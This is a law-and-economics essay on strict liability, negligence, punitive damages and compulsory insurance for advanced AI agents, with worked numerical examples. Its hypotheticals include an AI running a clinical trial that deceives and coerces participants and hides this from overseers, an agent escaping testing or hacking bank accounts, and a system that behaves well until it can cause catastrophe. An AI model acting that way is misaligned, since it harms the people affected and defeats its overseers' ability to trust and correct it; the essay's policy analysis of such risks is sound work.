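An analogy to chemical pollution provides another argument for strict liability. Weil includes hazardous waste disposal among the activities that courts already treat as abnormally dangerous. Stolen model weights resemble a chemical leaking from a buried drum, because both can keep doing harm after the owner has lost control of them. The main difference is that the weights, unlike the chemical, can do harm only if someone runs them.

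English law has also added a foreseeability requirement that could matter for AI. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery contaminated a water company's borehole. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills occurred. An AI developer might argue that harm from an unexpected behaviour was also unforeseeable, but the leading companies have warned about so many dangers that few judges would believe them. In the United States, much of the strict liability for toxic waste comes from legislation, so toxic waste is a better precedent for legislatures than for courts.

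Other scholars would treat an AI agent like an employee. An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. This would help victims of fraud. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law usually gives strangers no claim for purely financial losses, so someone cheated by a badly tested AI sales agent might recover nothing. If the law treated the agent's fraud as its company's, the victim could recover the money.

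It would work less well in other cases:

- An employer generally does not pay for what an employee does outside the job. If an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds someone unconnected with the purchase, its company could say that the fraud was not part of its task.
- The employee must have done something wrong, and carelessness is hard to define for software. Courts could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but the comparison would mean nothing once most doctors relied on the same model.
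- A developer stops resembling an employer once a customer has downloaded the model and runs it alone.

It is also unclear who the employer is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares the user of an AI agent to a landlord who authorises an estate agent to let a flat. On that view the user would be liable for the agent's wrongs, which is the opposite of what Aguirre wants. But Krook would add separate strict liability offences for developers, covering public harm and systemic risks.

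### Whether judges would extend the category

Weil thinks that judges could and should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. His paper calls this step "a substantial doctrinal innovation", but he considers it consistent with the purpose of the category and says courts should take it if the evidence persuades them that AI poses a significant risk of human extinction. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, a law review article by Renee Henson, gives judges a more modest reason: the makers of AI admit they do not know what it can do.

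Although most of this debate is about what courts ought to do, the sceptics have the better argument about what courts will do. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) say in the Lawfare article *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that advanced AI could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, but that courts are quite hesitant to add activities to that category. Porcaro, who favours adding it, concedes that the category has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. A victim would have the most promising case if an agent escaped during internal testing and physically hurt them, because the developer would have sold nothing and few other companies would be doing the same thing.

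Judges may also see little need for a new rule, because negligence already covers many likely accidents. The Lawfare article describes three:

| Accident | What the developer may have done wrong |
|---|---|
| Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines | Contained the test poorly |
| A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts | Failed to guard against a dangerous malfunction |
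| A criminal uses a model to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage | Released the model without checking for misuse or adding effective safeguards |

In each case, the victim can identify something that a more careful company would have done. The claim about the criminal is the least certain, because a court might decide that the misuse was unforeseeable. American states already disagree about when a gun manufacturer is liable for a shooting.

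Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something clearly unacceptable, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury could infer from that alone that its developer had been careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Judges could adopt either version by extending the rules they already use for accidents that rarely happen without carelessness. They seem much more likely to do this than to rule that AI is abnormally dangerous, and it would give many victims most of what they need.

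van der Merwe and colleagues still see a place for strict liability where courts would struggle to judge whether a developer was careful, where the evidence is hard to obtain, or where the fear of a negligence claim would discourage companies from recording risks. All three are common in advanced AI, which is a good reason for a legislature to act even if judges will not.

### What a statute would settle

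A statute like Aguirre's would remove the main obstacles to strict liability, because judges would no longer have to consider whether AI is in common usage, whether care can make it safe, or whether a developer is more like a blaster or a dynamite factory. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that legislatures are free to enact such a statute.

Aguirre's statute could also reach further than the common law. Under the Second Restatement, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry loaded with dynamite runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian has to prove the driver was careless. Aguirre's statute covers "any harms", so it would seem to include an ordinary mistake by an advanced agent, such as ordering the wrong paint for a customer's neighbour. A narrower law could cover only harms connected with the agent's autonomy, generality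 and intelligence. Drafters should also specify whether stolen data and purely financial losses count, since judges might otherwise assume they do not.

Courts would still have to decide whether a system had all three traits if its developer never claimed a safe harbour, who was operating it, whether the victim was partly to blame, and how much the loss was worth. The Lawfare article suggests that legislation could also clarify who is responsible for misuse and how companies should share the damages.

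The victim would still have to prove causation, which may be the hardest part. Suppose a hospital's network fails and investigators find traces of two agents from different companies. Under the statute, the hospital would not have to prove that either company was careless, but it would have to show which agent shut the network down.

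## How strict liability is meant to change what developers do

Strict liability would help victims recover their losses, but Aguirre mainly hopes it would change what companies choose to build. The economic argument comes from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Negligence law can make people careful, but strict liability also gives them a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, or none at all.

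### Care and activity

Shavell's main example is driving. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and more driving means more accidents. Under negligence law, a careful driver pays nothing for these accidents, so she can ignore them when deciding whether to go out. She might take a drive that gives her a dollar's worth of pleasure but imposes two dollars' worth of risk on pedestrians. Under strict liability, she would expect to pay the two dollars, so she would stay at home.

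The model has four ingredients:

- *x* is the level of care.
- *y* is the level of activity, such as the miles someone drives or the number of customers using an AI agent. If *y* is zero, the activity does not take place.
- *l*(*x*) is the expected accident loss per unit of activity. It falls as care increases, but each extra bit of care helps less than the last.
- *a*(*x*, *y*) is the benefit to the injurer, after subtracting the cost of care.

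Social welfare, *W*, is the benefit minus the expected losses:

*W*(*x*, *y*) = *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* · *l*(*x*)

Under strict liability, the injurer gets the benefit and pays the losses, so her own gain equals *W*, and whatever is best for her is also best for everyone together. Under negligence, the court requires a level of care, *x̄*. An injurer who meets it pays no damages and keeps all of *a*(*x̄*, *y*), so she increases *y* until more activity would bring her no further benefit. She should stop earlier, when the benefit of one more unit has fallen to *l*(*x̄*), the expected harm from that unit.

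In a business, strict liability reduces use of a product by raising its price. Suppose that each month an agent costs $20 per customer to run and, even with proper care, causes an average of $5 of harm to strangers. Under negligence, competition pushes the price down to $20. Someone who values the agent at $22 subscribes, although the total cost, including the harm, is $25. Under strict liability the price rises to $25, and that person doesn't subscribe.

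Another remedy Shavell mentions is to keep the negligence rule and tax the activity. For AI, that could mean a charge for every hour an agent runs. But the government would have to estimate *l*(*x̄*), the expected harm per hour when due care is taken, for each agent. Strict liability leaves that estimate to the developer, who knows the system better.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer would earn $30 million from releasing an agent, and nobody else would gain or lose unless there was an accident. Without special precautions, there is a 10% chance of a $500 million accident, so the expected harm is $50 million. A precaution costing $20 million cuts the chance to 4% and the expected harm to $20 million. It prevents $30 million of expected harm for $20 million, so it is worth taking, and a court would find a developer negligent for skipping it.

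| Choice | Value to society | Developer's expected profit under negligence | Developer's expected profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the precaution | 30 − 50 = −$20 million | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Release with the precaution | 30 − 20 − 20 = −$10 million | 30 − 20 = +$10 million | −$10 million |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under either rule, releasing without the precaution is a bad choice for the developer. Under negligence, the developer buys the precaution and releases the system, because the remaining $20 million of expected harm falls on other people. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm too, so it cancels the release. The rules lead to different decisions for any release worth between $20 million and $40 million to the developer. It would cancel a release worth less than that under either rule, and go ahead with one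 worth more, which is worthwhile even after counting the remaining harm.

Ramakrishnan thinks a court could reach the same result under negligence law by finding the release itself careless. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts seldom judge driving this way. They ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a large car. Ramakrishnan accepts this for driving, but thinks the social norms that excuse drivers do not excuse companies that release dangerous AI.

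Even a willing court would struggle to judge whether the release was worthwhile. After paying for the precaution, the developer has $10 million left, which is 2% of the $500 million harm, so the release is worthwhile if the remaining risk is below 2% and harmful if it is above. A jury looking back at one accident could hardly tell a 4% risk from a 1% risk. Under strict liability, the jury doesn't have to estimate the risk, but the rule relies on the developer's own estimate. A developer that wrongly believes the risk is 1% will release the agent under either rule.

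### What outsiders cannot see

To find negligence, a court also has to know which precautions were available. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most other tugs had none either, but the owner still lost, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that a storm warning might have saved. The case shows that copying competitors is not a sufficient defence. Anyone could look up the price of a radio, but an outsider cannot look up what a different training method would have cost an AI company, or whether its engineers had thought of one. Kierans and colleagues argue that the secrecy of AI laboratories makes it hard to check their safety claims or decide who should be liable.

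In the worked example, suppose the developer's engineers know of a new monitoring method that costs $3 million and cuts the remaining risk from 4% to 1%. Nobody outside the company has heard of it. Under negligence, the method would reduce the developer's profit from $10 million to $7 million and save it nothing, since no court would blame it for leaving the method out. Under strict liability, the method would save $15 million in expected damages. It would also turn the cancelled release into a worthwhile one:

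30 − 20 − 3 − 5 = +$2 million

Strict liability can therefore lead to more releases as well as fewer, if it makes companies use safety methods they would otherwise ignore. It also gives them an incentive to invent new methods. Weil warns that this incentive is still too weak, because a safety discovery also helps rival companies and its inventor cannot charge them all for it. Weil would add prizes and public funding for safety research.

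Negligence has a compensating advantage because victims must investigate the company to prove fault. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits helped to start car recalls, and he notes that bad publicity can deter a company more than damages do. If victims could win without showing fault, the public might learn less about how AI companies work. The loss is probably modest, because victims who prove serious misconduct can get punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant. Families would therefore still have a reason to make claims like the one brought by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT. They alleged that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week to beat a Google launch. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly.

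### What the tiers add

Shavell's argument would support strict liability for chatbots and self-driving cars as well as for agents. Aguirre's version gives developers an added reason to leave out one of the three traits, because doing so returns them to negligence law. In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026), the law professor Deven Desai similarly hopes that strict liability could restrain the risky parts of the industry while leaving AI tools available to the public.

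Whether a developer gives up autonomy depends on how much autonomy earns and how much liability it brings. Let *V*ₐ be the yearly profit from an autonomous agent before damages and *V*ₚ the profit from a passive version. Let *D*ₐ and *D*ₚ be the damages the developer expects to pay for each. It will give up autonomy if:

*V*ₐ − *V*ₚ < *D*ₐ − *D*ₚ

Suppose the agent would earn $200 million a year and the passive chatbot $120 million, so autonomy is worth $80 million. The agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm, so its expected harm is $100 million a year, and under strict liability the developer expects to pay all of that. The chatbot causes $10 million of expected harm a year, but its careful developer expects to pay only $2 million, for occasional lapses and mistaken verdicts.

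| Situation | Extra profit from autonomy | Extra damages from autonomy | Developer sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $80 million | $98 million | The chatbot |
| A $20 million safeguard halves the agent's risk | $60 million | $48 million | The agent |
| Demand raises the agent's profit to $320 million | $200 million | $98 million | The agent |

If negligence applied to both products, a careful developer would expect to pay little in damages for either and would sell the agent in all three situations. The tiers change that decision only in the situation as first described. When customers want the agent badly enough, the developer sells it anyway and treats the damages as a business cost. This is acceptable in Shavell's model because the agent's benefits then exceed the harm, but it means that liability does not work as a ban.

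The comparison also becomes unrealistic when autonomy is very valuable. If autonomy earned a company $10 billion a year, the company would give it up only if expected damages rose by about $10 billion a year. A 1% annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would raise them that much, but no AI company could pay a trillion dollars, so the company's own expected loss would be much smaller.

The tiers favour passive systems slightly more than Shavell's model would. In this example, the chatbot is worth 120 − 10 = $110 million to society after subtracting all its harm, so society is better off with the agent as long as the agent's expected harm is below $90 million. But the developer switches to the chatbot once that harm passes $82 million. Between those figures, it chooses the chatbot even though the agent would be better for society. The $8 million gap is the part of the chatbot's harm that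 negligence law leaves with victims, and it works like a subsidy for passive systems. Aguirre would probably welcome the subsidy, because expected damages leave out dangers for which nobody could sue, such as a gradual loss of human control. If those dangers are real, a small bias towards passive systems is a worthwhile precaution.

A system avoids strict liability if it lacks any one of the three traits, so a developer that has already made its system passive gains no further protection by making it narrow as well. The developer will also give up whichever trait costs it least, which may not be the one that makes the system most dangerous. For example, the maker of a warehouse agent would lose few customers by limiting the agent to refrigeration, and would much rather do that than have a person approve every temperature change. To qualify for the exemption, though, the maker would have to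 train a specialised model.

### Benefits the developer does not capture

The worked example assumed that the developer received all the benefits of the release. Ramakrishnan's main economic objection is that general-purpose AI also benefits many people who never pay its developer. A company that must pay for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit will release too little AI.

Suppose the release also brings $25 million of benefits to outsiders, perhaps because the agent finds software flaws that hospitals can then fix. Its value to society becomes 55 − 20 − 20 = +$15 million. Under strict liability, the developer still expects to lose $10 million and cancels the release. Under negligence, it goes ahead, which is now the right decision. But this result is partly luck, because under negligence the developer ignores the remaining harm as well as the outside benefits. If those benefits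 were only $5 million, the release would leave society $5 million worse off, and the developer would still go ahead.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, answered that governments should combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, likewise recommended grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that produces such benefits. In the example, a $25 million grant for releasing the agent would turn the developer's $10 million loss into a $15 million gain.

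Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave many smaller decisions distorted. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $5 to the person asking and causes an average of $1 of harm, because a few people use the information to hurt themselves. The benefit exceeds the harm, so the developer should let the chatbot answer. But customers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra answer earns the developer almost nothing and would cost it $1 under strict liability. The developer would therefore train the chatbot to refuse, even if it received a grant for developing chatbots. Only a payment for each useful answer would change that, and no government is likely to run such a scheme. Under negligence, the developer could let the chatbot answer freely as long as doing so was reasonable.

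This is a good argument against strict liability for all AI, but Aguirre's tiers avoid much of it. The medicine chatbot is passive, so its developer would stay under negligence law. Ramakrishnan's example of a system that suggests diagnoses to doctors could usually stay under negligence law too. He even allows, for the sake of argument, that fully autonomous and general agents might do more harm than good while medical systems do more good than harm, which is roughly the line Aguirre draws. The tiers help less if a company's chatbot and agent are the same model, since the company would have to offer a separate passive version.

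The objection stands for agents, because strict liability would make the developer of an agent that writes software refuse too many requests for code that could be useful or malicious. Ramakrishnan adds that once many agents can attack computer networks, releasing another one might help defenders more than attackers. He cites vaccines as a warning, since liability probably drove some makers of a very beneficial product out of the market. Insurance may also be hard to get, because nobody can list all the ways people might misuse a general system. Shavell's 1980 model leaves this problem out by assuming that companies care only about average losses. A cautious company without insurance might cancel even a release worth more than $40 million.

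Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its makers believe, customers will pay higher prices and development will continue at about the same pace. This holds only for benefits that customers receive themselves, such as hours saved at work. A developer can't charge a hospital that is safer because of an agent it never bought, so a subsidy or some public purchasing would still be necessary.

### Looking for dangers and disclosing them

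A company that tests its product may create evidence for people who later sue it. According to Ramakrishnan, the evidence can show that the product was able to cause their injury. It can also show that the company knew about the danger, which makes punitive damages possible. Companies therefore have a reason not to test too thoroughly. Regulators make manufacturers of other dangerous products test anyway, but AI developers mostly face no such requirement.

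Strict liability would remove part of this problem. A developer would owe ordinary damages for harm its system caused even if it hadn't known of the danger, and testing could save it money by finding a flaw before an accident. It would therefore have more reason to look for dangers than under negligence, at least where it expected victims to trace the harm back to it.

It would have less reason to help them trace it. Ramakrishnan's example is the choice between keeping a model on the company's own servers, which can log what users do, and publishing its weights. Suppose the possible harm is again $500 million:

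| Way of releasing the model | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Chance that victims can trace it | Expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the company's servers | 4% | $20 million | 90% | $18 million |
| Published weights | 8% | $40 million | 20% | $8 million |

Publishing the weights doubles the expected harm but cuts the damages the developer can expect to pay by more than half. Negligence law has the same weakness, though a court applying it might find the developer careless for choosing the riskier method. Under strict liability, choosing carefully does not reduce ordinary damages.

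A statute could deal with this by presuming causation. If a developer kept no usable records and its model could have caused the victim's harm, the developer would have to prove that another system caused it. This would be hard on companies that publish weights, since they cannot record what strangers do with their models, but those companies have also given up the ability to stop the harm.

Safe harbours also encourage disclosure, because a developer has to show an auditor its evidence to qualify for one. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation can both make companies safer and reduce their liability, and a safe harbour would provide that reduction. The developer of an agent with all three traits has much less to gain from disclosure. Unless it can meet the very demanding standard for a controllable system, even strong evidence of safety will not reduce its liability, and any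 damaging evidence could still lead to punitive damages. For these systems, a legal duty to test and report would work better than liability.

### Victims and users

People who expect full compensation may be less careful. A pharmacy chain might be able to prevent $3 million of expected losses by spending $1 million on backup cooling. If an AI developer will repay all of the chain's losses, the chain has little reason to buy the equipment.

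Shavell considers a rule that denies compensation to careless victims. The pharmacy chain would then buy the backup system, but it would still have no reason to cut back on a risky activity, such as storing large stocks in warehouses that agents control. Shavell proves that no liability rule can get everyone's behaviour right, because that would require the injurer and the victim each to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is the better choice when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. That is usually true when an agent harms strangers, who can do little to avoid the harm. Appendix C of Keep the Future Human does not mention careless victims, so a statute should add a rule about them.

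Customers, unlike bystanders, choose to use the system. In Shavell's model, a negligence rule works well if customers know the risks, because they weigh a product's benefits against the losses they might suffer. They buy too much if they underestimate those risks. Strict liability corrects this by adding the expected losses to the price, although money cannot make up for a death. The correction is valuable for AI agents because few subscribers know how often an agent makes a disastrous mistake.

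Strict liability does less to discourage risky use once customers have subscribed. Shavell gives the example of a power mower whose manufacturer pays for all injuries, which leaves the owner with no reason to mow less often. Similarly, someone paying a flat fee for an agent may give it another risky job because doing so costs nothing extra. Developers could respond by charging per task, with a higher price for moving money than for drafting an email.

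### Moving abroad and leaving the field to rivals

A strict law may also push development to other countries. Weil concedes that this could happen, but notes that a foreign developer would still be liable for harm to people in the country that passed the law. Collecting the money would be difficult if the developer had no assets there, so Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Until such treaties exist, Aguirre's rule could help because it covers companies that host a model as well as those that create it. If a foreign developer rented servers from an American cloud company, victims could sue the cloud company, which has American assets. Victims would often have no one to sue who could pay if the harm came from a model that people download and run themselves.

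The careful developer in the worked example may therefore do less good by cancelling its release than the table suggests. If it releases the agent with the precaution, the expected harm is $20 million. If it cancels and a rival beyond the courts' reach offers the same agent without the precaution, the expected harm is $50 million. Cancelling reduces the expected harm only if the chance that such a rival does this is below 40%. That chance may stay below 40% for some time for the most advanced agents, which few companies can build, but it is probably higher for agents that a dozen laboratories can match within months.

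The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has argued that differing liability rules across US states would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) responds to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Aguirre's safe harbours for weak and low-compute systems would protect many small companies, but not one that built a highly capable agent. That company would have less money than a large one to pay for insurance or for the harm the agent did.

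## Harms too large for any company to pay

Even a very large company can run out of money if its AI system does enough damage. The economic case for strict liability assumes that developers pay for all the harm they cause, which is impossible when the harm exceeds everything they own. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studied how people and firms behave when they are judgment-proof, meaning that they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 just like one that costs $30,000, because they would lose all their money either way.

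### How limited assets weaken deterrence

Take a developer with $100 billion in assets whose agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm:

- Expected harm to society: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year
- Developer's expected payment: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

A precaution that costs $1 billion a year would halve the risk, sparing society $5 billion of expected harm. The developer refuses it because it would save the developer only $50 million. The developer also has too little reason to abandon the agent. If the agent earned $500 million a year, releasing it would be profitable, even though the expected harm is twenty times those earnings.

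Shareholders may have more to lose than the company's current assets. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the standard model leaves out future profits, which a bankruptcy would also wipe out. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had a market value in the trillions. For owners with $3 trillion at stake, halving a 0.1% annual risk of losing it would reduce the expected loss by $1.5 billion a year, so they would pay for the $1 billion precaution. They would still refuse one that cost $4 billion, although society would gain from it.

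Trout doubts that limited assets are the main reason AI companies take too much risk. He thinks neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In his view, the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter at least as much. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most commercial insurers could cover. He is probably right that the technology giants could pay that much, but none of them could pay $10 trillion.

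In Shavell's model, negligence law can also make a judgment-proof firm more careful than strict liability does, which is awkward for Aguirre. Suppose the precaution that halves the risk costs only $80 million. Under strict liability it still saves the developer just $50 million, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the required precaution owes nothing even if disaster strikes, so it would spend $80 million to avoid the whole $100 million of expected liability. This works only if a court can identify the precaution, but where it can, Aguirre's rule might produce less care than the negligence rule it replaces. A legislature could avoid that by adding penalties for carelessness that do not depend on a company's wealth, such as revoking its licence.

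Weil said on the AXRP podcast that courts cannot compensate for human extinction, for a collapse so severe that courts stop working, or for a disaster that bankrupts whoever caused it. He gave the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. The company's expected gain is therefore $50 billion, while the expected harm to everyone else is $80 billion, before counting future generations. The company's staff would die too, which gives them their own reason to be careful, but a much weaker one.

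### Charging for the risk in smaller accidents

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If a system causes a modest accident that could easily have been far worse, its developer would pay compensation for the harm done, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Punitive damages would equal that expected loss, divided among the hundred participants, so each would receive $20 million.

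Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate.
- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm that courts can compensate.
- *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the expected injury also halves the risk of disaster, *E*ₚ is 1. If it cuts that risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2.
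- *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all the harms that courts can compensate.

The last fraction gives more of the money to victims of the most revealing accidents. Suppose an agent does $10 million of harm by deceiving patients, with an *E*ₚ of 1, and another $10 million by misreading delivery addresses, with an *E*ₚ of 0.2. The average is 0.6. If *N* is $2 billion, the patients share about $1.67 billion and the delivery customers about $0.33 billion. The developer therefore gains more by fixing the deception than by fixing the address errors.

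### How often the smaller accidents must happen

The clinical trial example leaves out how likely the lawsuit was. If the developer had only a one-in-ten chance of facing it, a $2 billion award would make the developer expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be ten times as large to match the risk. Weil's formula makes this correction if *C*ₜ is the harm the developer should have expected, which is how he defines it, but not if a jury estimates *C*ₜ from the harm the system has actually done, which he suggests as a practical method.

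For the developer with $100 billion, the awards must add up to an average of $10 billion a year. The size of each one depends on how often smaller accidents happen:

| Smaller accidents | Award needed for each | Can the developer pay it? | Punitive damages it expects to pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance a year | $1 trillion | No | $1 billion |
| 10% chance a year | $100 billion | Yes, with everything it has | $10 billion |
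| One a year | $10 billion | Yes | $10 billion |
| Ten a year | $1 billion | Yes | $10 billion |

If the chance of a smaller accident is 1%, the threat of bankruptcy still raises the developer's total expected loss from $100 million to $1.1 billion a year. But a precaution that halved both risks would save the developer only $550 million, so the developer would still refuse to spend $1 billion on it. Punitive damages work fully only if smaller accidents are at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, because the catastrophe costs 100 times what the developer owns.

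The risk of extinction would require a much higher ratio. A one-in-10,000 chance of extinction has an expected cost of $8 trillion, so damages that covered it would bankrupt the company after the first smaller accident. That prospect would probably deter the company from releasing the system if such an accident were likely, but if it were unlikely, the company could gamble on never having one.

Weil told AXRP that the accidents need not happen, provided developers expect them to. The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere suggest that, for agents that hack, smaller accidents are common enough for Weil's remedy to work. But the public knows about some of these break-ins only because the AI companies disclosed them. If each disclosure could cost a billion dollars, companies would disclose fewer incidents, so the remedy would need a legal duty to report them.

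### Objections to the punitive awards

Under current law, plaintiffs usually have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, which is harder than proving negligence. Weil would award them against careful developers too. Many states also cap punitive damages (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). A state legislature could remove both obstacles, but not the limits that the US Supreme Court derives from the constitutional right to due process.

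In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were much more than a single-digit multiple of the compensation. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. He has some support from *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court upheld $10 million on top of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court by giving companies fair warning, which is plausible but untested.

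The awards would also make some victims very rich for modest injuries. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) considers sending part of the money to an AI safety fund. This would not weaken deterrence, because the developer would pay the same amount.

Estimating the risk is harder. Weil suggests that evaluators list the scenarios in which a system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would multiply the chance that the system is capable of causing it, the chance that it would do so, and the harm. A scenario with a 10% chance of capability, a 1% chance of use and $1 trillion of harm adds $1 billion to *N*. The total is a minimum, since evaluators will miss some scenarios. It should reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed at the time of release.

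Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects juries' estimates of catastrophic risk to be improvised and erratic. Companies might then decide that good lawyers are a more reliable investment than safety research. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. He adds that erratic estimates are acceptable as long as they are right on average.

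Differences between jury awards don't average out when some awards exceed what a company can pay. If half of juries award nothing and half award $200 billion, the average award is $100 billion. But a company with $100 billion pays only $50 billion on average, because it cannot pay more than it has.

Developers might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, they could train an agent not to deceive people in the situations most likely to end in a lawsuit. Weil raised this worry and replied that the formula divides a fixed total among the accidents that remain. If a developer cuts accidents from ten a year to one, the award per accident rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, so the developer still owes $10 billion a year.

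The reply holds only while accidents stay fairly common. A developer that reduces the yearly chance of an accident from 10% to 1% cuts its expected punitive damages from $10 billion to $1 billion, even if a catastrophe is as likely as before. The developer would save the same amount without any effort if its system behaved well until it was powerful enough to succeed in causing a catastrophe. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his remedy does not work for disasters that are unlikely to come with any warning.

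### Compulsory insurance

Judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the harm they might cause, have little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium covers losses the victim would otherwise have borne. The law would therefore have to require insurance.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows how requiring liability insurance can help when people could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay only $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, and they will give up the activity if it is worth less than that to them. They may also become more careful if the insurer can see their precautions, because lowering the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points then cuts the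 premium by $500. Without insurance, it would reduce their expected payment by only $100. If the insurer cannot see the precautions, cover makes people less careful, and the state may do better to require a minimum level of assets instead.

Weil would make AI developers buy more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do. The developer could then release the system only after persuading an insurer to offer an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough money. This would also constrain executives who dismiss the danger, because they would have to convince an insurer who stands to lose money if they are wrong.

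The main limit is the size of the insurance market. Weil puts the largest available policies at about $10 billion, and Trout thinks no company has more than $20 billion of cover in total. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. For the developer with $100 billion, $20 billion of cover would raise the expected payment for the $10 trillion disaster only from $100 million to $120 million. The same cover would matter far more to a start-up with $1 billion whose agent could do $20 billion of damage, because it would multiply the money available to pay for the damage by about twenty.

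Even $20 billion of cover would be hard to arrange for AI. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Beyond about $500 million, he expects them to refuse. He therefore recommends a narrow mandate:

- Only the few most advanced developers would have to buy cover, of $2 billion or more each.
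- The policies would cover named catastrophes, including those that insurers normally exclude.
- Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

AI companies would form a jointly owned insurer to supply the cover, or the government would make existing insurers share the risk. Joint ownership gives each company a reason to watch the others, because they all pay for one member's disaster. Trout has a stake in the idea because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but his figures clearly show the limits of insurance.

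Insurers would also struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout cites the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers could price each company's risk accurately. Premiums might instead depend on the size of a developer's business and the industries it serves. That would discourage wide deployment but do little to reward better safety work. Insurers could partly make up for this by refusing to cover any developer that lacked particular protections.

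If no insurer will cover a system at any price, the insurance requirement becomes a ban. That would be a serious drawback for AI in general, and Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that the insurance costs of strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Aguirre would probably welcome a ban on systems with all three traits, but a legislature that wants one should say so rather than leave the decision to underwriters.

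Another way to enlarge the pool is to make rivals pay. Benjamin Friedman's proposal, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would require the leading AI companies to jointly cover damages that one of them could not afford, with riskier companies paying larger shares. Five companies with $100 billion each could pay up to $500 billion, only a twentieth of $10 trillion. Sharing liability would also give the companies good reason to press for higher safety standards across the industry.

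### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers were meanwhile cutting back existing cover. In 2025 W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect companies' directors, professionals and trustees, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The exclusion removes cover for almost any claim arising from the use or development of AI.

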